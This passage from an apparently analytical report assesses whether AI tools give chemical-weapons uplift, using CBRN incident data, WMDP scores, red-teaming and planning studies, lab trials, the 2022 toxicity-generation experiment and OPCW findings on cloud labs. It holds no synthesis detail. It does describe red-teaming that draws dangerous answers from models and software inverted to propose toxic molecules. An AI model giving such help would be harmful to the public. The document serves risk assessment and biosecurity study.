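A wider set of cases reduces the dependence on Aum. Binder and Ackerman (2021), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database. It covers 517 events from 1990 to 2017 in which ideologically motivated non-state groups or individuals pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The entries include attacks, failed attempts, plots and early steps towards a plot (START, *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*). *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents pursue these weapons, reports that only 224 of the 517 events involved actual use.

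Recorded plots fairly often get as far as using a toxic chemical, but they rarely cause mass casualties. The National Academies count about 400 chemical incidents between 1990 and 2020, about half of which reached the point of use. START describes more than 200 uses of all four types of weapon, most with few casualties and "a handful" with many. Even those few are open to question. NDU Press (2018), in an article on weapons of mass destruction, finds doubt about either the attackers' intentions or the number of casualties in each supposed mass-casualty case it considers, including a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia.

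If "a handful" means five out of 200, the rate is 2.5%. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval is wide, running from about 0.8% to 5.7%. The interval is also valid only if the attacks are independent, and they are not. A few dozen groups carried them out, so they provide less information than 200 attacks by separate groups would. Binder finds three surges, by Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in the newer version of the database, or 43%, happened during an active insurgency.

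In Binder's newer figures, the toxic or radioactive material itself killed at least one person in 65 of the 284 attacks. That is 22.9%, though Binder gives 31.3%. In another 28 attacks, nobody knows how many people the material killed. If it killed someone in all of them, the share would rise to 32.7%. The 546 known deaths average about two per attack, or eight per fatal attack.

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier edition of the same data and found 965 deaths in chemical events alone. The total probably differs because it includes all deaths in an event, even those from bullets or explosives. The paper also reports 2.22 deaths "per attack" but divides by 434 chemical events, many of which were plots that never became attacks. Dividing by actual uses would roughly double the figure.

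The injury totals are harder to reconcile. Binder gives at least 5,845 people injured by the material in all attacks, while the Japanese benefit records list more than 5,800 for Tokyo alone. That would leave fewer than 45 injuries for the other 158 attacks in which Binder says somebody was hurt, which is impossible. The database must use a much lower figure for Tokyo, perhaps one that leaves out people with mild symptoms. Combining the two sources would mix different kinds of injury.

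#### How secrecy and small numbers distort the record

START's researchers use only public sources, so they miss plots that governments keep secret and plots that nobody discovers. Missing failures make attackers seem more successful than they are, while missing attacks and unreported casualties make the totals too low. Binder also suggests that some people who carried out conventional attacks may first have considered chemical ones without anyone finding out. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots, 12 of which led to a conventional plot.

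Countries also differ in how open they are. In START's separate database of perpetrators, 34.6% of individuals operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the country's open courts. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others in 35 years. A sudden rise in recorded events may therefore come from one government's decision to publish.

Sources for an individual event can also be unreliable. Breiger (2016) explains that POICN's researchers exclude sources they judge incompetent or biased, then grade each event by how many independent sources remain. An event with only one source gets the lowest grade. The grades help users leave out doubtful cases, but leaving them out may remove real attacks in places with few journalists.

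POICN excludes attacks by governments and purely criminal attacks. The criminal cases matter for judging what non-experts can do. Binder's team found 12 individuals with criminal motives who each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and only one of them was known to have an advanced education. Most chemical attackers therefore need not be scientists to kill several people. This was possible without any AI help, so the baseline should include such attacks. The 12 killed an average of 17 people each, which is still below the usual thresholds for mass casualties.

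Another database shows a similar pattern over a longer period. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* counts 347 chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2018, with 921 deaths and 13,361 injuries. A single event, a mass murder in Uganda attributed to a cult, accounts for 200 deaths in such data, and one doubtful entry of this size can change the average for the whole period.

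### How fast the harm happens

Chemical weapons mostly injure people within minutes, hours or days of exposure, although some effects develop late or last for years. The Tokyo attack began at around 8 a.m., and St Luke's hospital had seen more than 600 victims by the end of the day. After the Ghouta attack, Médecins Sans Frontières reported that three hospitals it supported received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve poisoning in less than three hours. *Acute Health Effects and Outcome Following Sarin Gas Attacks in Khan Shaykhun* reports that after another attack in Syria, all 17 patients at one hospital arrived on the day of exposure. That sample is too small to show how quickly most victims found care, but it is consistent with the larger cases.

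An epidemic gives health authorities weeks or months to find cases, isolate them and develop treatments. A chemical release leaves little time to respond, but the number of people exposed soon stops rising. The same group could still prolong the danger by attacking again, as Aum did nine months after Matsumoto.

Responders may lose much of the available time working out what has happened. In Tokyo, emergency calls came from 15 subway stations, and dispatchers did not realise at first that the calls had a common cause. Warning systems can shorten this delay by combining reports from different places and alerting hospitals before patients arrive. They are less help to the people closest to the release. In Matsumoto, the seven people who died at the time all died outside hospital.

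Medical preparedness affects how many exposed people die. Hospitals need staff who can recognise poisoning, suitable treatments on hand, a way to remove contamination and a plan for separating the few critical patients from the many with mild symptoms. They also have to protect their own workers. *Gaps in Prehospital Care* cites a study of 920 survivors treated on the day of the Tokyo attack, of whom 164 (18%) were medical staff or rescuers. The medical review of the Japanese attacks concludes that local hospitals responded reasonably quickly after some initial difficulties. A similar release in a place with fewer hospitals could kill more people, and an estimate based on Tokyo would not account for that.

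Some of the harm continues long after the release, so a count taken at the end of the first week would miss it. In *Victims of 1995 Aum sarin attack struggling with PTSD, survey shows*, Japan Today reports that around a quarter of the victims who answered a support group's survey probably still had post-traumatic stress disorder 30 years after the attack. The share among all victims could be lower, because people with lasting problems may be more likely to answer.

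### Working out the expected harm

The formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the expected harm, which is the average number of deaths that an assessor would predict over a given period. In this invented example, there are 20 attempts in a decade, each has a 2% chance of causing mass casualties, and each success kills 100 people:

20 × 0.02 × 100 = 40 expected deaths.

Doubling either the number of attempts or the chance of success gives 80, and doubling both gives 160. An AI system that persuaded twice as many people to try would therefore add as much expected harm as one that made every attacker twice as likely to succeed.

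Forty is an average, but about two decades in three would have no deaths from a successful attack, because the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A long period without a successful attack is therefore compatible with a serious risk.

Successful attacks also vary in size. Suppose that one success in a hundred kills 20,000 people and the other 99 kill 100 each. The average successful attack now kills (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × 20,000) = 299 people, and the expected total is 20 × 0.02 × 299, or about 120. An attack that kills 20,000 would happen about once in 250 decades, but it accounts for 80 of the 120 expected deaths.

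The result depends heavily on how rare the extreme case is:

| Share of successes that kill 20,000 | Expected deaths in a decade |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48 |
| 1 in 100 | 120 |
| 1 in 20 | 438 |

The historical record is almost no help in choosing between these rows. The non-state attacks in Binder's data killed 546 people in total, so none killed 1,000. If the 284 attacks were independent and similar, we could be 95% confident that the true share of attacks killing that many is no more than about 1%. But the table uses the share among successful attacks, and there may have been only five of those. With so few, the same test allows a true share as high as 45%.

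The assumptions about AI also matter most in the extreme case. If AI help raised the share of extreme attacks from 1% to 2% and changed nothing else, the expected total would rise from about 120 to about 199. This might happen if AI helped capable groups, an effect that a trial with novices would not detect. The estimate relies on an assumption that the worst attack would kill 20,000 people. If it killed 5,000, the original total would be 60 instead of 120.

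An assessor can show this uncertainty by reporting expected deaths from ordinary and extreme attacks separately. In the example, ordinary attacks contribute about 40 whichever row is right, while extreme attacks contribute between 0 and 400. A policy that is worthwhile for the 40 deaths alone is worthwhile regardless of the estimate for extreme attacks. If a policy is worthwhile only because of extreme attacks, the assessor should state their assumed size and frequency, and explain why a group could do what no non-state group has yet done.

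## Testing whether language models help non-experts

Estimating expected harm requires a figure for how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. Evaluators have tried to measure this with multiple-choice tests, expert red-teaming, controlled planning studies and laboratory trials. Each method costs more than the one before it and comes closer to what an attacker would have to do. For chemical weapons, the public evidence includes planning studies but no laboratory trials.

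### Multiple-choice tests

The standard test of hazardous chemical knowledge is the set of 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It is a proxy because its developers removed the most sensitive material before publishing it. A high score therefore shows that a model can answer questions about the surrounding chemistry, and evaluators infer that it may also be able to answer questions about the dangerous parts.

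Several developers publish scores. In the table, the scores for the GLM models, Kimi K3 and Beam come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Nova scores come from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), and the rest come from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

| Model | WMDP chemistry score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% |
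| GLM-5.2 | 77.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 71% |
| Nova Premier | 66% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 64.6% |
| Nova 1.0 Pro | 63% |
| Beam | 62.4% |

None of these is a leading closed model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. With 408 questions, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a gap of less than about 6 points between two models could be chance. Chance could therefore explain Nova 2.0 Lite's lead over Nova Premier, but probably not its lead over Nova 1.0 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from 2025, scores within two points of GLM-5.3, so the test probably no longer separates strong models well.

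Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 43.3% for the chemistry questions, and every model in the table scores higher. But these comparisons with people are not very reliable, because the 60.5% baseline for the biology part of WMDP comes from only two experts working without reference material. Experts at work can look things up, and a test of recall doesn't measure whether they know where to look.

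The biology results show that quiz scores are a poor measure of practical help. Qwen-2.5-7b, a small model, scored 73.5% on WMDP's biology questions, well above the experts. When Shanghai AI Lab asked the same model to find errors planted in laboratory protocols, it scored 8.9%, while experts scored 38.4%. The model was much more reliable at picking out correct statements than at working out why a procedure would fail, and troubleshooting is what a beginner most needs help with.

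Newer tests are harder to pass by guessing. In some of the biology tests that Reflection AI uses, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. But the company cautions that such scores do not show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's results. In chemistry, osint4cbrne lists several tests besides WMDP and finds that they all measure whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses dangerous chemistry; none involves a human user.

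A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to give good advice. The evaluator first has to check that the model answered as well as it could, since refusals can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Refusals were a minor problem for gpt-oss-120b, which refused about seven of the chemistry questions (1.7%).

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length to see whether it will give dangerous help. They can follow up a vague answer or notice a risk that nobody thought to put in a fixed test. One alarming answer proves that the model can produce it, which Gupta and colleagues call an existence proof. They point out that this does not show whether non-experts would systematically do better with the model than without it.

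One problem is that the specialists' own knowledge may let them get much more out of a model than a beginner would. The exercise also usually has no control group, so it cannot measure uplift.

A red team that finds nothing provides limited reassurance. In one exercise on an earlier Amazon model, three experts scored the answers to 120 biological prompts. If an exercise of that size produced no dangerous answers, the true rate among similar prompts could still be as high as 2.5%. That limit assumes that the prompts were a random sample of what attackers would ask, and a list written by three people cannot be a random sample.

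Some later studies added control groups. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without language models from the summer of 2023. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. An OpenAI study of 100 experts and students found that access to a model gave at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither study covered chemical weapons.

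### Amazon's planning study

The Amazon study, by Gupta and colleagues, is more than three times the size of any of the ten earlier human studies they list. Nine of those dealt wholly or mainly with biology, and the tenth mixed all four types of weapon, so the Amazon study is the main source of separate results for chemical weapons.

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, vetted the roughly 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 participants across the four types. They left out people with no relevant training because they could not act on a model's advice. They also left out trained people, arguing that their existing skill would inflate the measured uplift. The second reason is weak because a control group with the same training would show how much of the result came from existing skill.

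Participants worked in three groups. The last column gives the numbers for the chemical part.

| Group | First day | Second day | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Planned with ordinary internet search | Revised the same plan with the model | 45 |
| B | Planned with ordinary internet search | Did not take part | 47 |
| C | Planned with the model | Did not take part | 45 |

This design separates two kinds of help. Comparing group C's plans with the 92 first-day plans from groups A and B measures "generative uplift", the model's help in creating a plan. Comparing the two versions of group A's plans measures "revisionist uplift", its help in improving one. The first day's session lasted six hours, and the second day's lasted four. Participants used the model heavily, averaging about 19 conversations per assisted plan across the whole study.

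At least two technical experts and two specialists in security or terrorism graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Facilitators had first removed any wording that revealed its use. If the scores were far apart, another expert also graded the plan. Graders were told to accept brief notes if the author could clearly have expanded them, so fluent prose alone should not have earned much credit. They scored each stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded.

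#### The decision rule and the chemical results

The study's central criterion is "material uplift". To meet it, the model had to improve at least one measure of plan quality in both the creation and the revision comparison. Each improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and span at least 10% of the scale, for example 10 points on a 0–100 scale.

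Three further criteria apply only to plans made with the model. At least 10% of these plans must receive an expert-level rating for instruction, and more than 70% must involve scientific or technical instruction from the model. The plans' estimated chances of success must also exceed the success rates of past plots. An overall finding of uplift requires meeting all the criteria.

| Criterion | Chemical result | Threshold | Met? |
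|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No measure passed in both comparisons | At least one measure | No |
| Expert-level instruction | 69% | 10% | Yes |
| Scientific or technical instruction | 97.8% | 70% | Yes |
| Average estimated chance of a release | 11% | 55% | No |
| Average estimated chance of at least 100 casualties | 11% | 3% | Yes |

The paper contains several inconsistencies. It reports 67 experts in one place but lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78. The 11 nuclear experts were probably mostly the same people as the radiological experts, since counting them once gives exactly 67. The group sizes across the four types add up to 531, not 527. A table note applies the 70% threshold to the success estimates, while the text applies it to scientific instruction. The text must be right, since the thresholds for the success estimates come from historical data and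 differ by weapon.

Two other ambiguities affect how much the results can be trusted. The paper calls the study a randomised trial only in an appendix. The main text says that the researchers tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, but does not mention random assignment, which would also tend to balance unmeasured differences. The paper also describes the criterion for the expert-level rating in two ways, so it is unclear whether the experts gave that rating to whole plans or to conversations with the model.

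#### How expert-level help can coexist with no confirmed uplift

The 69% figure covers only the plans made with the model. The paper gives no matching figure for plans made with internet search, so the rating alone cannot show any uplift. If, hypothetically, 66% of the internet-only plans had earned the same rating, the model's contribution would be 3 percentage points, compared with 49 points if only 20% had earned it.

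The material-uplift test did have a comparison group, and it showed no technical uplift for chemical plans. This makes a very large hidden gap less likely, though the two tests measure different things. The expert-level rating covers the accuracy, clarity and depth of the instruction, but a participant may still misunderstand part of it or leave a necessary step out of the plan.

Most of the model-assisted chemical plans had an expert-level rating, but the technical experts gave them an average chance of only 11% of leading to a release. The graders evidently saw a difference between good instruction and a plan that would work. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a baseline capability of such models and no longer separates the dangerous cases from the rest.

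Revised chemical plans improved on some operational measures, which cover the non-scientific side of a plot, and the improvement came close to the threshold. But no group revised its plans without the model. Four more hours and a fresh look would probably improve many plans, so the study cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of a second session. Requiring an improvement in creation as well guards against this problem.

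Oddly, the historical thresholds make it harder to raise an alarm about weapons that real attackers have used more often. Of 387 past chemical plots with an apparent intent to release something, 214 (55%) led to actual use, so model-assisted chemical plans had to reach 55% to cause concern. For radiological plots, the figure was 3 out of 42, so the threshold was 7%. The chemical plans reached 11%, which would have passed the radiological threshold.

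The experts' estimates are also hard to reconcile with that record. The technical experts gave the same average probability, 11%, for a release and for at least 100 casualties, which implies that almost every release would cause that many. In the historical data, only 11 of the 214 chemical uses did, or about 5%. Part of the gap may come from the task, since participants had to plan for at least 100 casualties and many real plotters had smaller aims. Even so, the estimates are better for comparing plans than for predicting what would happen.

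### What the Amazon study could have missed

A study may fail to detect uplift because there is none or because the study has too few participants. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

The creation comparison for chemical weapons has 45 plans on one side and 92 on the other. For a single two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is

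*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/45 + 1/92) ≈ 0.51.

*d* is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores vary from plan to plan. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, which is also the smallest difference that counts under its decision rule. The study's tests compare ranks instead of averages, so they would need a slightly larger difference if the scores followed a bell curve.

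Testing many measures at once raises the chance of a false positive. The study uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, but the paper does not give that number. If experts graded each of five stages on three technical and two operational measures, and each panel added two ratings of the whole plan, there would be 29 measures. Counting creation and revision separately would make 58 comparisons.

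| Comparisons | Level for each test | Detectable difference | In points, if the standard deviation is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.51 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.66 | 13 |
| 29 | 0.17% | 0.72 | 14 |
| 58 | 0.09% | 0.76 | 15 |

With 29 comparisons, a model that truly raised a score by 10 points would have only about a 35% chance of passing the creation test on that measure. It would also have to pass the revision test. If its chance of passing that test were 80%, and the two results were independent, its chance of passing both would be 0.35 × 0.80, or 28%. Even with 80% power in each comparison, its chance of passing both would be only 64%.

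These figures are somewhat pessimistic. Both comparisons use group A's first-day plans, so an unusually weak set of plans would make success more likely in both. A model that helped with every stage would also have many chances to pass, because it needs to pass on only one measure. Still, the study is much better at ruling out large improvements than moderate ones. Its strict rule makes a positive finding, such as the one for radiological weapons, more credible. An assessor who is more worried about missing real uplift needs to know whether each difference passed, its size and its confidence interval.

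### Laboratory trials

Planning studies leave out the physical work, which is what the dispute over tacit knowledge is about. The closest evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory. None had more than two weeks of earlier hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

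An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more favourable one later.

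That outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) achieved it. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial had too little statistical power because the work proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

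Other measures suggested that the models may have helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis added after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

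This benefit is modest for a single task, as Hong and colleagues say, but gains multiply across the stages of a programme. A factor of 1.42 at each of five stages would raise the overall chance of success almost sixfold. The lower end of the interval, applied in the same way, would cut that chance by more than three quarters, so the trial does not establish a sixfold gain. The combined result for the three core tasks showed no sign of such a gain either, but with only nine successes in total, it was very unlikely to show one.

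Records of how people worked help explain the weak result. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often produced wrong genetic sequences and reagents for another task. People with access to models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

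The researchers supplied the laboratory and its materials, so the trial did not test whether participants could have obtained them. It also used models from mid-2025, and both models and people's skill in using them have since improved. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why computer-based biology gave a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit. Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology tests. Some novices worked with language models and others with the internet alone, for as long as 13 hours on the most demanding tasks.

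Novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", according to the abstract. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. Accuracy itself was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about 3.4 times as high. Expressed as odds ratios, the laboratory trial's result for cell culture is about 1.8, and its result for the three core tasks is about 0.8.

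Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, so better models cannot explain the gap. The kind of task probably explains much of it. A participant only has to submit an answer to a written question, and a model can often supply that answer directly. On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices using models. In a laboratory, the participant still has to put the answer into practice and work out what went wrong.

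The two samples also differed. Ten people without a science or engineering background did all the written tests, six of the eight, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals. Novices with models beat human experts on three of four tests, but the comparison is uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The computer-based study had one exception, a long virology task on which the internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%, which is no meaningful difference. For this task, the researchers gave participants the published paper that contained the essential method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, part of the uplift in the other tests came from finding the right source, and a person who already had it would gain less from a model.

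An assessor who had seen only the written tests would have expected novices to do far better in the laboratory than they did.

### The missing chemical trial

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested whether language models help non-experts with chemical work. None of the ten earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues list was such a trial, and the participants in their own study only wrote plans. The best evidence therefore comes from planning studies for chemical uplift and from biology for physical work.

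The biology result may not apply to chemistry. Beginners can lose cells to contamination or neglect, a difficulty that many chemical procedures don't have. But dangerous chemicals can injure the person handling them, a risk that nobody in the biology trial faced. The first difference makes chemistry easier for beginners and the second makes it harder, so the laboratory trial's factor of 1.4 is at best a rough starting point for chemistry, and its wide interval should be even wider.

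A chemical trial could use harmless tasks that need the same practical skills. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, advises researchers to consult specialists on which skills matter most, and to submit their plans to an ethics board because laboratory work can injure participants. It also asks them to state a study's limits, since no single study can answer every question about a threat model. The biology trial suggests that researchers would need a pilot study to find out how often beginners succeed without help before they choose the trial's size, because a trial in which almost everyone fails gives little evidence of how much a model helps.

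## Judging chemical design software and automated laboratories

The trials described so far tested chatbots, which give advice that a person must carry out. Chemists also use software that designs molecules or plans how to make them, and laboratories where machines run the experiments. Assessors have to judge these tools separately because an automated laboratory might do some of the hands-on work that novices found hard in the biology trial.

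### What the tools do for ordinary chemists

Molecule-generating software proposes new molecules with properties a chemist specifies. A drug developer might want one that acts on a particular protein and is unlikely to be toxic. The software generates many candidates and ranks them by their predicted properties, so the developer can test a few dozen instead of thousands. The concern about misuse is that the toxicity predictions a developer uses to reject harmful molecules could also help someone look for them.

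Synthesis-planning software takes a molecule and suggests how to make it. It works backwards through simpler chemicals until it reaches ones the chemist can obtain, a process called retrosynthesis. Chemists have long done this by hand, and the software saves time by learning from large databases of past reactions. The OPCW working group on AI finds that the software can also lower the technical barrier to planning.

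A plan is still only a prediction. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes "hidden variables" that chemists rarely control for but that can change an experiment's result, such as seasonal changes in laboratory conditions. Chemists pass on such details privately, if at all, so software that learns from published reactions is likely to miss them.

Automated laboratories come in two main kinds, though one facility can be both. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry them out, which gives more people access to equipment. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one. The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science* lists access to complex experiments and fewer human errors among the benefits for researchers. An attacker who lacks skill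 or equipment might value the same access.

These tools apply mostly to research and development, where weapons specialists expect AI to help most, though only incrementally. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) conclude in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a paper on export controls, that services such as cloud laboratories would usually help with only some steps of a weapons programme. Researchers use these services mainly to run many experiments quickly, so the services are less relevant to production than to research. Production matters because the harm from a toxic chemical depends on the quantity released.

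### The 2022 toxicity experiment

The best-known evidence about molecule-generating software comes from *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a short 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins. They set commercial drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules, and it generated tens of thousands that it predicted to be very toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons.

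The experiment showed that software built to find medicines could also search for harmful molecules. But every result was a computer prediction, so the experiment did not establish that anyone could make the molecules, that they would be as toxic as predicted, or that they would be more useful to an attacker than known chemicals. Some later accounts present the predictions as fact. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), for example, says the model was "inverted to generate lethal compounds", although nobody had tested whether the compounds were lethal.

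A long list of predictions may contain few correct ones. Suppose software screens a million molecules for a property that 1,000 of them have. If it identifies 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will list 900 correct molecules and 9,990 incorrect ones. Only about 8% of the list would be correct, even though the software seems accurate. These figures are invented, and the share of correct predictions in the 2022 experiment is unknown.

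The results included known weapons, which is some evidence that the predictions were better than chance. But such software tends to be most reliable for molecules similar to those it was trained on, so its most reliable results may add the least to what an attacker could already find out.

The experiment also had no comparison group, so it shows that a capability exists but does not measure uplift. An alarming answer in expert red-teaming has the same limitation. An assessor would still need to know who could use the results and whether they would have any reason to. Bajema and Zarka's specialists doubted that most attackers would have a reason.

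Some developers go further and play down the risk from chemical AI in general. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) argues that the chemistry language model it introduces mainly organises existing knowledge, and that people expert enough to misuse it could probably get that knowledge elsewhere. The argument is reasonable for skilled chemists who want to repeat known work. It is weaker for software that proposes new molecules, and it leaves out the time that even an expert might save.

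Chemists use toxicity prediction to drop dangerous candidates before anyone is exposed to them, so removing it altogether would be a poor response. It is more practical to control who can use the most capable software and to monitor what happens when a design reaches a laboratory.

### From chemistry agents to automated laboratories

In 2023, researchers introduced the first well-known chemistry agents built on language models, including ChemCrow and Coscientist. Both connected a language model to chemistry software and laboratory equipment so the model could look up information, plan an experiment and have a machine run it. The demonstrations involved ordinary chemistry, and the tasks were short by later standards.

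Progress since then has been uneven. In September 2025, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* still described many uses of these models in chemistry as prototypes. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that members of its working group, which met that month, thought automated synthesis was largely confined to research and development. They agreed that work with toxic chemicals still required substantial human involvement and expertise, which limited the immediate risk of misuse.

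On Demand Pharmaceuticals' work with medicines gives a more concrete idea of how far automation can replace skill. The company told the working group about software that guides users, including non-experts, through making or preparing a medicine. The software also records what goes in and what comes out, and the company is developing cameras to check that people use the right materials correctly. In a six-month pilot, the company delivered about 12,000 doses of seven drugs.

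The pilot suggests that non-experts can do careful chemical work when specialists have already designed the process, supplied the materials and built the checks. It provides much less evidence about what a non-expert could do starting with only an idea. In the discussion afterward, the group noted that the software made synthesis more approachable but the initial design and formulation still needed expertise. An assessor should therefore ask how much of a service's apparent ease comes from AI and how much from the people who prepared the work.

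By 2026, researchers were paying more attention to what an AI agent in a laboratory should be allowed to do. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), from the University of Toronto, presents an agent for self-driving laboratories that works with limited authority. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes boundaries and control mechanisms for these laboratories. This work suggests that agents have become capable enough for their permissions to matter, but it does not show that they can run a dangerous project from start to finish.

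Cloud laboratories are already in commercial use, but there are few of them. A RAND study cited by the OPCW working group identified 15 organisations that provide them. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to much higher counts and warns that exaggerating the risk could alienate people whose help biosecurity needs. Contacting every provider would be feasible while there are so few, but much harder if the market grew quickly.

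Governments may encourage that growth. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary of a bill in the US Congress, describes a proposed national network of cloud laboratories that would produce biological data and give researchers better access to equipment. The bill concerns biology, but it shows why a policy that simply restricts access would meet resistance, since many researchers can't afford the equipment that a shared laboratory offers.

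Rules have not kept up with the technology. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, finds that screening at the point where a digital design becomes physical work is still largely voluntary. When a customer designs an experiment in one country and robots carry it out in another, it may be unclear which authority should check the order. Brockmann and colleagues also find that many start-ups and other newcomers know little about export controls, even when established chemical companies know them well.

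### What the OPCW working group concluded

In March 2026 the OPCW published the working group's final report, the fullest official study of these tools in relation to chemical weapons. The Director-General had asked the group to identify risks and opportunities for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The group's 15 members came from 14 countries and worked from January to December 2025. Three belonged to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, and the rest were outside experts, mostly from universities and companies.

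The members included employees of Google DeepMind and the chemistry software company Chemical.AI. They knew the tools directly, but strict controls might affect their employers. The group agreed its recommendations by consensus and drew on 26 presentations and published research instead of running its own trials. Its findings are therefore informed judgements about where the technology is heading, not measurements of how much it helps an attacker.

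The group's main concern is that combining design software with remote laboratories could reduce the need for tacit knowledge and let a customer order work without handling materials or equipment. Authorities have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but the group warns that this approach may miss part of the activity when somebody else's laboratory does the work.

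The laboratory's purchases of supplies would still leave records, but these would point to the laboratory and not to the customer who wanted the experiment. Investigators would need the provider's own records to connect the two, which is why the group gives so much weight to logging, identity checks and controls on the jobs that customers submit.

This concern is compatible with the group's view in September 2025 that the immediate risk was limited. That view was about the technology at the time, while the final report also considers what might happen as equipment becomes more standardised and easier to operate remotely. The group does not estimate how soon this will happen. Assessors should check whether each service reduces reliance on skill rather than assume that all of them do.

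Two of the 16 recommendations deal directly with tracking the market. The group wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that anyone can use without verification. Staff would use the list to contact providers and explain the Convention to them. The group also wants the OPCW to monitor automated laboratories, work with their developers and run technical assessments and exercises based on real uses.

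A list would show where safeguards are missing, but the OPCW has no mandate to make companies add them. It would also do little about open-source software that people run on their own computers, since there may be no provider to see how they use it. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation on the report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif stress that the group gave a scientific assessment and left political questions to the Director-General and member states.

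#### Benefits for verification and detection

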